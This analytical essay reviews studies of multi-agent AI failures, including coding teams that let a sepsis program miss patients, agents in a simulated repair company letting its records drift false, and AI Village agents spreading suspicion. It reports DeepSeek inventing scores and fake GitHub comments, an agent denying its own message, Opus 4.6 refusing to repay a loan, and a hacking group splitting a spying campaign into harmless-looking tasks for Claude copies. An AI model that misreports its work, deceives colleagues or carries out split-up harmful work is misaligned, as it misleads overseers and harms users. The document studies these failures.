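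Evidence from team size is mixed on whether narrower jobs lower agents' ethics scores. If they do, teams of eight should score lower than teams of two, since their agents presumably have narrower jobs. In the software tasks, however, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for single agents. With Opus 4.5, scores did fall as teams grew.

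None of these tests varied whether each agent saw the full request or whether the writer had to answer objections, so they are a weak test of the explanation. The paper also lists experiments on review among its contributions but does not report their results.

### Nobody's job

In the follow-up, Srinivasan and colleagues tested review and several other remedies, starting with a team whose coders could not message each other and adding one change at a time. Review by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the project manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

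A group chat helped some models but not others. In the sepsis task, it recovered 54 of the 59 points that Mythos Preview's teams had lost, but none of the 35 that Opus 4.6's teams had lost. A shared channel should have helped more consistently if missing context alone explained the losses.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished program was safe and could change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, slightly more than the 24-point gap between teams and single agents. Adding a safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing the work, brought the gain to 32 points. In the news task, where the gap was 12 points, a safety lead alone gained only 1.5 points, and a lead with the document gained 8.5 points.

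Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it miss patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the sepsis gap from 24 points to 4, but the news gap only from 12 to 10.

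The sepsis result is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers controlled each team's organisation, so they can say what effect it had, but they only observed whether agents tested or fixed anything, so they can't say what effect testing and fixing had. The model reading the transcripts also had each run's final score, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

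The program's harm to patients was noticed by at least one of the nine agents in only about 27 per cent of the ordinary team runs. If all nine had been equally likely to notice, independently of each other, each would have had about a 3 per cent chance of noticing in a given run (1 − 0.73^(1/9) ≈ 0.03).

This is why a team can behave badly even when each member behaves well. Eight coders can each write their assigned part correctly while nobody checks whether the parts together send sick people home. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents should usually stay within their assigned tasks, because rewriting each other's work without permission can also do harm.

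People can also exploit the same gap. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking jobs and then had other copies of Claude carry them out. Anderson argues more generally that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have.

Teams of similar models may be especially prone to this. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell much more steeply in groups of models from one family than in mixed groups. The Shen and Srinivasan studies mainly used teams whose agents all ran on the same model, so mixed teams might do better.

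### The company that stopped the clock

Rohit Krishnan looked for a failure in which honest agents produce a false record, which is different from a team making a harmful choice while knowing all the facts. In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (Strange Loop Canon), he describes a simulated repair company called Helios Field Services. Its five agents were in charge of operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance, and each could see and change different parts of the company's email, tickets and billing records.

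The agents had to handle an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical, caused partly by a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning that decision. The engineering agent read this and described the order of releases, leaving the decision out entirely. The operations agent read the engineering agent's version and changed the repair ticket to "monitoring". By round 6, the company's records no longer contained the cause.

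The billing record was also wrong. It showed the contract's clock for timing the outage as stopped, but by then the clock had run past the point at which Helios should have opened a credit and a review for the customer. Krishnan writes that the agents' stated reason for the change contradicted the entry, and that a human manager who did this would be guilty of misconduct.

The decisive evidence arrived in round 5, and all five agents saw it, but they wrote five more reports without correcting anything. This happened with or without pressure from the company's leadership. When Krishnan gave the scenario to a single agent, with the same random seeds (numbers that make a simulation repeat the same events), the record stayed accurate.

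Details were lost in the early rounds, much as doubts are lost in summaries. That loss doesn't explain what happened after round 5, because by then every agent had the evidence. Krishnan suspects that the agents preferred their own earlier accounts and would not go beyond their job descriptions. This explanation is consistent with the coders leaving safety to someone else, but he did not test it.

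### How many scenarios he tried first

Krishnan reports that many earlier scenarios produced no such failure. The agents were cautious when a scenario looked like an invitation to cover something up, and they kept describing a serious fault as serious when the evidence of it was plain. Some early instructions were to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, which revealed the right behaviour. Shared documents also prevented the failure, because the agents then worked like a group editing one note.

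Krishnan kept adjusting the company until teams went wrong, so the result shows that teams can go wrong but not how often they do. He says several later scenarios also worked, but does not give the number of runs or the share that failed.

The comparison with a single agent has a related weakness. Choosing a scenario because the team failed in it would make teams look worse than they are if some of those failures were bad luck. A fairer test would choose new scenarios before seeing how the team or the single agent performed in them, then run each scenario many times.

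The failed attempts also help identify the conditions for drift. The record drifted when each agent saw only part of the company, the evidence arrived late and the instructions did not stress accuracy. Many real companies work under these conditions. However, Krishnan has some commercial interest in the subject because his Strange Lab offers to prepare companies for using agents.

### Can the comparison be trusted?

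The consultancy results depend on models grading other models, and the graders might reward cautious wording. Shen and colleagues used seven models from different companies as graders and also had people rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a client followed them. People also rated single agents higher than teams, with averages of 0.72 and 0.38, but the gap was somewhat smaller than in the models' ratings, which averaged 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of these raters was an ethics specialist.

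The software results avoid this problem, but a useless program can still score well on safety. A program that treats every patient gets full marks because it catches every case of sepsis, but it doesn't help decide whom to treat. With Opus 4.5, most single agents used a simple method that tended to treat every patient. A team's lower safety score can therefore mean that it made a more serious attempt at a difficult task.

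The patients and borrowers in these tests were fictional, and an agent might behave differently if it thought a case was real. But the single agents faced the same cases, so this can explain the gap only if a case seems less real to a team than to a single agent. Shen and colleagues accept that real projects would be more complicated.

Teams may also do better at business goals just because they use more computing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that teams should be compared with the best single agent given the same total budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step questions when both had the same reasoning budget, which fits the Village's few solo runs. *PACE* (2026) notes that messages and role descriptions leave each agent in a team with less room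 to reason.

Shen and colleagues let the single coder take more steps, but they do not report matching total computing. Extra computing could lower ethics scores indirectly, because a team that tries more approaches is more likely to find one that saves money, and in these tasks saving money means missing patients. Running a single agent several times and keeping its cheapest program would show how much of the gap comes from trying more approaches.

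The follow-up partly addresses this. In the sepsis task, teams of the same nine agents with a safety lead and a safety document caught about as many cases as single agents did, so having many agents does not by itself make a team choose the more harmful option.

### One agent to keep the record

Krishnan suggests giving one agent the job of keeping the company's official record and directing this kind of work. The other agents would report what they had found, and the record keeper would decide what to write about the cause, the ticket and the contract clock. It would also be responsible for correcting the record when new evidence arrived, so it could not leave the correction to another agent.

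He did not test this. The single agent's accurate record is encouraging, but that agent had done all the work itself, so it did not depend on other agents' reports. A record keeper that read only those reports would have learned about "release timing" from the finance agent and could have recorded the same incomplete account. To avoid that, it would need to read the original tickets and logs.

The safety lead is the closest thing to the record keeper that anyone has tested. It was also responsible for the whole and could correct other agents' work, but it could run the program and count the missed patients. A record keeper that can see the customer's systems can check just as easily whether an outage is continuing, though the cause may be harder to establish.

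Relying on one agent also means its mistakes can reach everyone, as the manager's did in the tests by Xie and colleagues. A record keeper should therefore link each entry to its supporting evidence, so that another agent or a person can check it independently.

An accurate record would not stop a team from making a harmful choice. The consultants who proposed targeting poor postcodes described their plan openly, and the record keeper would have written it down correctly.

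## Disputed facts in a larger AI Village (March to August 2026)

In March 2026, the agents in the AI Village came to doubt an accurate, timestamped log of a chat message because the agent that had posted the message denied doing so.

The Village had grown since four agents searched for an imaginary contact list, with 12 agents in early March, 22 in July and 27 by late August. By late August, AI Village was also running 11 agents in a separate village open to the public. The newer models were more capable and more willing to contradict each other, but one agent's guess could still become a belief they all shared.

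### A message in the spaces

From 5 to 13 March, the agents built a role-playing game for people to play in a browser. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules. Each morning, every agent privately rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into the game and hide their role, while the others tried to keep the eggs out. Up to four times a day, the agents could hold a five-minute meeting and vote a suspect out until the next morning.

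With 12 agents, there would be an average of two saboteurs a day and at least one on 89 per cent of days, so some suspicion was reasonable. Tekofsky describes in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* how the agents came to suspect GPT-5. Technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the other agents wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 announced that it had found the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with this, and they voted GPT-5 out. GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur during the game.

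The script was just badly indented. According to Kozobarich, DeepSeek had converted the irregular spacing into E's and G's by a rule it made up, and got the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, which contains "EGG" twice. If each of the 14 letters were chosen by coin toss, "EGG" would appear at least once about 90 per cent of the time, and 1.5 times on average, so DeepSeek's method would have incriminated almost any agent with untidy code.

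The rules were another reason to doubt the accusation. An egg counted only if the organisers could recognise it as an egg, so a saboteur would have gained nothing by hiding one in a code that only DeepSeek could read. Five minutes was enough time for the agents to point this out or to try the same method on someone else's file.

### The confession that Sonnet denied

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a saboteur on one day and accidentally revealed this in a routine progress update to the group chat. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed at once, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat.

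Some agents could not find the message. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich writes that the group had lost confidence in its own records by the end of the day.

Sonnet may have been lying, as the game required, or it may have lost track of what it had posted. Either way, its denial was almost worthless as evidence, because a saboteur and an innocent agent would both deny being a saboteur. The log was much stronger evidence, but the organisers had forbidden the agents to look for saboteurs on the Village's public website, which ruled out one easy way to check. Opus 4.5 also had some reason to distrust itself, because these agents do imagine messages. In November, it had given up a true belief about a missing comment after the same colleague warned it.

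The agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an organiser told them that the failure was real. They acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

### How suspicion misleads

In 2025, the agents believed a contact list existed because a colleague had mentioned it. In the game, an agent that expected a trick could take almost anything odd, such as silence, a crash or untidy code, as a sign of one. Tekofsky points out that clumsiness can look like sabotage to more competent agents. A suspect was not cleared when no egg was visible, because a good saboteur would have hidden it well.

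DeepSeek's suspicion led to GPT-5's removal from the game only because the other agents trusted DeepSeek. An agent told to be suspicious still has to decide whom to suspect, and it may accept the first accusation it hears.

The agents also missed some real eggs despite their suspicion. They had written a program that scanned new code for words such as "omelet", and it caught most attempts. But Sonnet 4.5 got a phoenix past the scanner, which counted as an egg because the mythical bird supposedly lays them. Opus 4.6 then drew an egg shape using only numbers in the code that controls the game's appearance. The team repeatedly declared a perfect defence that day while the egg was already in the game. According to AI Digest's summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were the only two eggs to get through in more than 300 sets of changes. The scanner was a useful check, but the agents took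 a clean scan as proof that there were no eggs of any kind.

### How Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up its adversary

Gemini 2.5 Pro had distrusted its own computer for much longer. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, February 2026) described how the Village's Claude agents gradually adopted Gemini's belief in bugs and gave up on tasks they could have done. Gemini had already renounced this belief once, in December 2025. After the Village's director told the agents that most of the problems were their own mistakes, Gemini recorded in its memory that its whole framework was flawed.

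It relapsed, and by June 2026 it believed that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was working against it. On 22 June, the organisers asked all the other agents to help and told them to remain true to what they thought was logical and real.

AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes the conversation that followed. Gemini wanted to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, and thought a blockade was stopping it. When a web search for firewall tools worked normally, Gemini concluded that the adversary filtered by keyword and that it had found a way around the filter. Gemini would presumably have taken a failed search as evidence of a blockade too, in which case more searching could not correct the belief.

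Several agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, urged Gemini to run two commands before it changed any firewall settings. One was curl, which fetches a web page without a browser, and the other simulated installing a program. Meanwhile, GPT-5.4, which could see and control Gemini's screen remotely, found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had noticed were normal for a firewall.

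Both commands worked. Gemini wrote that the results disproved its "network blockade hypothesis" and retracted its belief in the adversary. The simulated installation was weaker evidence than Gemini thought, because it can run from lists already stored on the computer. But fetching a page requires a connection, and so does downloading the Hyphanet installer, which Gemini did next at about 8 megabytes a second.

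AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the whole recovery took nine minutes. The AI-written summary places the tests about an hour after the organisers' request, so the nine minutes may cover only part of the conversation.

Gemini may also have given in to pressure. Fifteen agents had come to help, and some told it bluntly that the adversary was imaginary. Gemini said that going straight to the firewall would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative", so it may have run the tests partly to be cooperative. In the Mandela-effect experiments, groups talked models out of correct answers in much the same way. Here, however, curl would have failed if Gemini had been right about a total blockade, no matter how many agents disagreed.

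A week later, Gemini's memory still contained the correction, though a week is a short time given that its December retraction did not last. It had also resumed work on the Village's goals, with no more success than before. It now blamed its failures on bugs instead of an adversary, when most of the trouble came from its own misclicks. The tests had established whether its network was blocked, but nobody had tested whether its clicks were landing in the right place.

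### The loan

From 6 July, each agent had its own goal. Claude Opus 4.6 had to make as much play money as possible on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events with a currency called mana (Ṁ). AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the agent started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000, which Claude Opus 4.5 had relayed. On 5 August, the agent wrote that it absolutely intended to repay the loan.

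The most detailed account of what happened next is *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* by floomf2653, a reader who followed the Village. floomf2653 links most steps to the Village's recordings and warns that the times may be slightly off. Opus 4.6 had bet on the tennis player Jannik Sinner and then realised that it had hallucinated two of his Grand Slam titles.

| Pacific time | Event |
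|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 am | Opus 4.6 notes that the loan is due the next day and considers selling its Sinner bets at a loss. |
| 1:55 pm | Opus 4.5 asks three Manifold users to send money. Immediately afterwards, somebody breaks into Opus 4.6's account and sends most of its mana away. |
| 2:24 pm | A user called crthpl asks, through Opus 4.5, for Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 passes this on to the group chat and to a user called aydi. Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message and invites crthpl to email it directly. |
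| 2:33 pm | Opus 4.5 tells crthpl and another user about this reply, but not aydi. |
| 3:16 pm | GLM-5.2 warns Opus 4.6 that crthpl has repeated the demand in a Manifold message. |
| 3:24 pm | GLM-5.2 tells the group about a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". |
| 3:57 pm | Opus 4.6 changes "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". |
| 7 August, 9:42 am | Opus 4.5 reads its own messages to aydi, does not remember them and suspects a hacker. |
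| 12:07 pm | Opus 4.6 says it will not repay the lender, even if aydi gives it the full amount. |

AI Digest's profile confirms that somebody stole the key to Opus 4.6's account from an unprotected file and took Ṁ1,765, which was later returned, and that Opus 4.6 then refused to repay the loan. But the profile does not mention GLM-5.2's warnings, and AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* does not mention the loan. The evidence that GLM-5.2 influenced the others therefore comes from floomf2653's reading of the recordings. That account has one obvious error, dating GLM-5.2's monitoring to 5 August when the linked recordings are from 6 August.

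### How requests became a campaign

GLM-5.2's goal was to maximise the wellbeing of AI systems. It kept a numbered list of patterns, and "Pattern 14" covered attempts to manipulate agents. It logged crthpl's message as instance 58 and called it "channel-switching", meaning that crthpl had tried a second route after a refusal. But less than an hour earlier, Opus 4.6 had asked crthpl to contact it directly, and crthpl did so with a Manifold message instead of an email.

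According to AI Digest, GLM-5.2 is careful about small facts and corrects its mistakes in public. Here too, it was right that the messages existed and asked for the money, but it had not established that the senders were coordinating. Most of them had a financial stake in whether Opus 4.6 repaid, so they had the same reason to write even without coordinating. One creditor accusing a borrower of a scam is also not proof of manipulation when the borrower has the money and the debt is real.

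Some suspicion was still justified, because thieves had just emptied the account and floomf2653 accepts that some of the later messages were malicious. But once the agents had "pressure campaign" in their memories, they treated all of the messages as attacks, including a polite reminder and an offer of money to help with the repayment.

Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message, so dozens of small payments arrived along with requests to repay. One user sent Ṁ5,000 and asked Opus 4.6 to use it for the loan. At the time, the agents classed these payments as pressure. In a later draft post, three agents described them as the community spontaneously restoring the balance after the theft. An AI Digest summary written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 still refers to "spontaneous community donations". The senders' messages, which a reader of the summary would not see, contradict that.

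### Opus 4.5 and its own messages

The next morning, aydi offered to help pay off the loan. Opus 4.5 found this very suspicious and looked back through their conversation, where it saw a message from its own account about sending everything to the lender. It had never told aydi about the refusal, so nothing in the conversation showed that the plan had changed.

By then, the agents' memories described this demand as an attack that Opus 4.6 had bravely resisted. Opus 4.5 did not remember helping to pass the demand on, so it concluded that somebody had impersonated or hacked it. GLM-5.2 agreed, and the supposed impersonation became instance 66 of Pattern 14.

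Opus 4.5 forgets nearly everything it sends, so not remembering the message was poor evidence that it hadn't sent it. Checking the group chat could have settled the question, because Opus 4.5 had relayed the same demand there under its own name the previous afternoon. Instead, it compared the message with its notes and believed the notes when the two disagreed.

AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports only that a reader later attributed the supposed impersonation to a gap in context. The recordings that floomf2653 cites show Opus 4.5 sending the messages, which makes the reader's explanation much more likely.

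### Why did Opus 4.6 refuse?

floomf2653 thinks that GLM-5.2's label changed Opus 4.6's mind. The timing supports this. Before the warnings, Opus 4.6 was planning to sell its bets at a loss, and it had sent Ṁ100 as a partial payment in good faith. It rewrote its memory 33 minutes after the message about a campaign. From then on, it turned down even offers that would have left it better off for repaying.

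A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.6's goal was to maximise its mana, and repaying would cost it Ṁ5,150. It gave this reason on 7 August and again in a later account quoted in AI Digest's profile. By that account, it also bet against its own repayment to make a profit. Unlike fear of manipulation, wanting more mana would explain that bet.

The timing of the money may also have mattered. On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 could not easily repay its debt, so intending to repay it required no sacrifice yet. By the next morning, according to the agents' draft post, it had more than Ṁ5,800. It could have paid the whole debt and kept about Ṁ650, slightly more than it started with, but keeping its promise now conflicted with its goal.

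Opus 4.6 may have refused to act on a relayed message at 2:24 pm out of ordinary caution after a theft, but that caution cannot explain why it still refused once it had the money and knew whom it owed.

The goal may have given Opus 4.6 a motive to refuse, and the label may have made refusing look principled. This happened only once in the Village, to one copy, but researchers could separate the two effects by starting many copies of Opus 4.6 from its memory as it stood on the afternoon of 6 August, half with the line about the loan campaign and half without. If both groups refused equally often, the label probably made little difference.

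### What the agents checked

| Claim | Who checked | Against what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blockade has cut off Gemini's computer (June) | Gemini and GPT-5.4 | The network | Gemini gave up the claim |
| The requests for repayment are a coordinated campaign (August) | GLM-5.2 | Its own list of patterns | The claim entered other agents' memories |
| Somebody has impersonated Opus 4.5 (August) | Opus 4.5 | Its own memory | GLM-5.2 recorded an impersonation |

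Gemini's claim of a blockade was easier to test, because a blockade has to stop traffic. No command can reveal whether three strangers have a secret agreement, but the agents did not need to know that to decide whether Opus 4.6 owed the money. The debt depended on the loan, which Opus 4.6 admitted taking. The agents could have tested the impersonation in a few minutes.

The agents' roles also differed. In June, the helpers did not share Gemini's belief, and the organisers had asked them to consider whether it was true. In August, GLM-5.2 was looking after Opus 4.6's wellbeing while Opus 4.5 passed on its messages and wrote about the episode on Substack, a newsletter site. Each relied on what the others reported, and none was assigned to question it. A reader with access to the recordings supplied the correction after Opus 4.6 had refused. floomf2653 therefore credits the Village's openness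 with making it possible to establish the facts afterwards, but is unsure whether it protects anyone during an incident.

### When agents resist each other

Agents in the Village used to go along with most joint projects, but by late August their responses were more varied. While Gemini was recovering from its belief in the adversary, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to get it to adopt a performance metric that DeepSeek had made up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along. The organisers had caught DeepSeek deceiving others more often than any other agent.

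DeepSeek continued to invent scores. Its goal that summer was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it awarded itself points for them. In one report quoted by AI Digest, it rated the quality of its relationships at 84.25 points. Three other agents (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2) repeatedly warned it against keeping score. DeepSeek apologised and described its scores differently, but continued to keep them.

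An external check had more effect. In September, DeepSeek reported posting seven technical comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and receiving a reply from a project's maintainer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had been posted. A broken tool had failed without an error message, and DeepSeek had filled in the results itself. DeepSeek then stopped claiming comments that did not exist and lowered its score for itself from 98 to about 30, though the new score had no more basis than the old one.

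GLM-5.2 was among the agents that objected to DeepSeek's scores, but it did not question its own numbered list of attacks.

It is also hard to predict when agents will object. When the agents had to train a leader for themselves, GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the most advanced models, immediately agreed and expanded it. AI Village found that Opus 4.7's memory seemed to have primed it to seek consensus and avoid distractions. As with Opus 4.6 and the loan, an agent's note to itself may have determined how it treated the next message.

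Agents still almost always agree when another agent asks them to do something. They agreed to 96 per cent of 306 requests from Opus 4.5 and 97 per cent of 266 from GLM-5.2, about the same as the 96 per cent for o3's requests in 2025. However, they followed through on 91 and 92 per cent of these requests, compared with 71 per cent of o3's. Many of the requests were probably sensible, so a high rate of agreement is not a fault in itself. But because agents follow through more often, they are now more likely to carry out a mistaken request.

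## Anthropic's tests of conformity and group judgement (August 2026)

Most of the false beliefs in the AI Village began with one agent and spread through the chat, but agents can also make the same mistake separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop".

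Up to 80 copies worked together in these experiments, whereas the Village runs one copy of each model. Some tests ran hundreds of times, but all the agents were Claude models.

### Why copies make the same mistake

Two agents with the same model, software and context have the same chance of making any given choice. If a model picks a particular name 60 per cent of the time in a given situation, about 18 of 30 copies will pick it, even if none of them can see what the others are doing.

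The same goes for errors. Suppose 30 companies each have an agent read safety notices, and each agent misreads one notice in ten. If their errors are independent, about three agents misread a typical notice, and ten or more do so only about once in 2,200 notices. If they all make the same errors, all 30 read nine notices in ten correctly and misread the tenth. Both cases average three errors per notice, but in the second, whenever one agent misreads a notice, no other agent has read it correctly and can warn the rest. A program that blocks false claims between agents, like the one Xie and colleagues built, would not help, because these agents don't exchange claims.

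Agents sometimes made similar choices even when they could talk to each other. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

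Identical choices can also do harm even when each one seems reasonable. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. That might work for one agent, but in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

None of these tests had a human comparison group. "MVP" is programmers' usual abbreviation for a first working version, so some human teams would have picked the same name. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in ordinary use, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude. But models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, so a mixed population may be less varied than it looks.

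Anderson worries that many agents working in the same company codebase or reading the same popular website could encounter something there that makes them all misbehave at once. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, which he says is unusual at present.

### One liar among four scouts

A second experiment tested whether an agent can work out which colleague to distrust. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than models. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of a certain route, and one lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

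The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. One contradiction shows only that one of two scouts is wrong. If scout B contradicts A and later contradicts C, B is most likely the liar. The listener has to remember who disagreed with whom over several decisions to notice this.

The researchers compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, whatever the contradictions. If three scouts put a road's speed at 50 and the liar puts it at 10, the average is 40, and the listener wrongly takes another road with a speed of 45. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout as soon as it has contradicted two others. The score is the share of the distance between the two policies that a model covers:

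(model's accuracy − trust everyone) / (learn who lies − trust everyone).

As an invented example, trusting everyone might give 60 per cent accuracy and learning who lies might give 90 per cent. A model that scores 84 per cent has gained 24 of the 30 possible points, or 80 per cent.

Newer models did better. On the route task, Claude Mythos 5 kept an accuracy of about 85 per cent as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. This is better than the record of the Village's agents would suggest, but the test gave the listener a second report to compare with the first, which the Village's agents often lacked. Only o3 had reported on the contact list, for example, so the other agents had nothing to check its report against.

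The rule for finding the liar also assumes that the other scouts do not share a mistake. If two scouts make the same false report, the rule throws out an honest scout that disagrees with them, because it has contradicted two others. Two copies of a model that misread a document in the same way would cause this error without lying.

### The fact that only one agent has

The third experiment used hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted. A group succeeded if the better option won a majority. Each model went through 400 episodes.

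Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, while groups using the other models succeeded between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts from the start was right nearly 100 per cent of the time, whichever model it used.

That last figure shows that the facts were sufficient and that each model could weigh them, so the gap between it and the group's score measures what the group lost because its knowledge was divided. The gap was about 15 points for Mythos 5 and 64 to 83 points for the other models. A group that decided by a single coin toss would have been right half the time, which is more often than most models' groups were right after discussing the question.

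With 400 episodes, chance can account for only a few points either way, so Mythos 5's lead is real for these scenarios. However, the gap does not show how the fact got lost. The agent that had it may never have mentioned it, or may have mentioned it and then deferred to the others, or the others may have ignored it. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the first two ways. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that people discuss shared facts far more than facts only one of them knows.

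An earlier study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), separates these causes. It tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents given all the facts. The researchers then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

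| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the favourite, then all vote | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent states all its facts before the discussion | 93% | 98% |

Once every fact had been shared, the agents nearly always used the facts properly, so most of the loss came from facts that nobody mentioned. These 18 tasks were harder than usual for ordinary discussion (Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 per cent on the full set), so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Telling agents to share everything they knew helped much less than making them do it. On three of the tasks, the instruction raised GPT-4.1's score from 23 to 47 per cent.

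Li and colleagues also gave those three tasks to people. Human groups scored 13 per cent before discussion and 39 per cent afterwards, while people with all the facts scored 60 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 1 per cent before discussion and 23 per cent afterwards, compared with 73 per cent when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about 54 per cent of the gap between the initial and full-information scores for people, and 31 per cent for GPT-4.1.

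### More trust or less?

An agent does worse on the liar test if it believes a source too readily, but it can do worse on the hidden-profile test if it doesn't believe a lone colleague who contradicts the consensus. Anthropic concludes that an agent cannot rely on a single overall level of trust, because lowering it to fix one problem makes the other worse.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose one agent disagrees with the other three. Half the time it is lying, and half the time it has the decisive fact. A listener that believes such an agent with probability *t*, whatever the circumstances, is wrong with probability

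½*t* + ½(1 − *t*) = ½.

The value of *t* makes no difference. The listener does better only if it accepts true reports more often than false ones. If it accepts 90 per cent of the true reports and 20 per cent of the false ones, it is wrong 15 per cent of the time.

Besides reputation, people rely on institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from people who stand to gain but protect a lone witness. In Anthropic's view, such institutions bring misplaced trust or distrust to light by changing the incentives around communication, not by making anyone a better judge of truth. Agents have no court to appeal to and "no colleague who remembers them".

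The last point is not quite true of the Village, where GLM-5.2 kept its list of supposed manipulation. But GLM-5.2 misread the loan requests, which shows that such a record has to be accurate before anyone can use it to decide whom to trust.

The two tests may also conflict less than the argument implies. The liar was exposed because it contradicted other scouts. In a hidden profile, the decisive fact is new to the other agents but need not contradict anything they know. An agent that distrusted only contradictory reports would catch the liar and still listen to a colleague who shared the decisive fact. And if agents never mention most of the decisive facts, as the results with forced disclosure suggest, how much they trust each other is a secondary problem.

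Trust could still matter once a consensus has formed. Forced disclosure brought out all the facts before any agent had taken a side, so no agent had to disagree with the group on its own. Instructing agents to be more sceptical can help some groups and harm others. When Li and colleagues also told one agent in four to dissent, GPT-4.1's groups rose from 23 to 49 per cent on the same three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 31.

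### Do better models form better groups?

Mythos 5 did best at both finding the liar and using hidden facts. If models differed only in how much they trusted other agents, a model that did better on one test should have done worse on the other. Mythos 5 must have been better at judging when to trust, or at choosing what to say, or both. This result is the main evidence against the view that agents need new institutions more than they need better models.

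Mythos 5 is only one model from one company, though, and groups of the other models all scored far lower. Anthropic writes that performance on hidden profiles increases with intelligence, but a jump from 36 to 85 per cent looks more like something specific to Mythos 5 than a steady trend. Its training may have included more teamwork. It may also have recognised the puzzle, which psychologists have written about since 1985. Testing groups that mix Mythos 5 with older models would help to show whether its advantage comes from speaking up or from listening.

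Even Mythos 5's groups, with four honest members and a short discussion, failed about one time in seven. If a team made ten such decisions and the risks were independent, it would get all of them right only about 20 per cent of the time. With the simple rule about sharing facts and objections, GPT-4.1, a much older model, reached 80 per cent on a different set of tasks. The two sets are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that a good procedure can help as much as several generations of model improvements.

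Other research is mixed on whether more capable models form better groups. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its reasoning ability reliably predicted how well its groups did. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67 per cent, while groups of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than the model did when given all the facts. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), eight models fought simulated wildfires in teams, and the medium-sized Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 beat larger models such as GPT-5.4. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested mixed teams of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On tasks where one right answer is enough, these teams beat their average member but not their best one.

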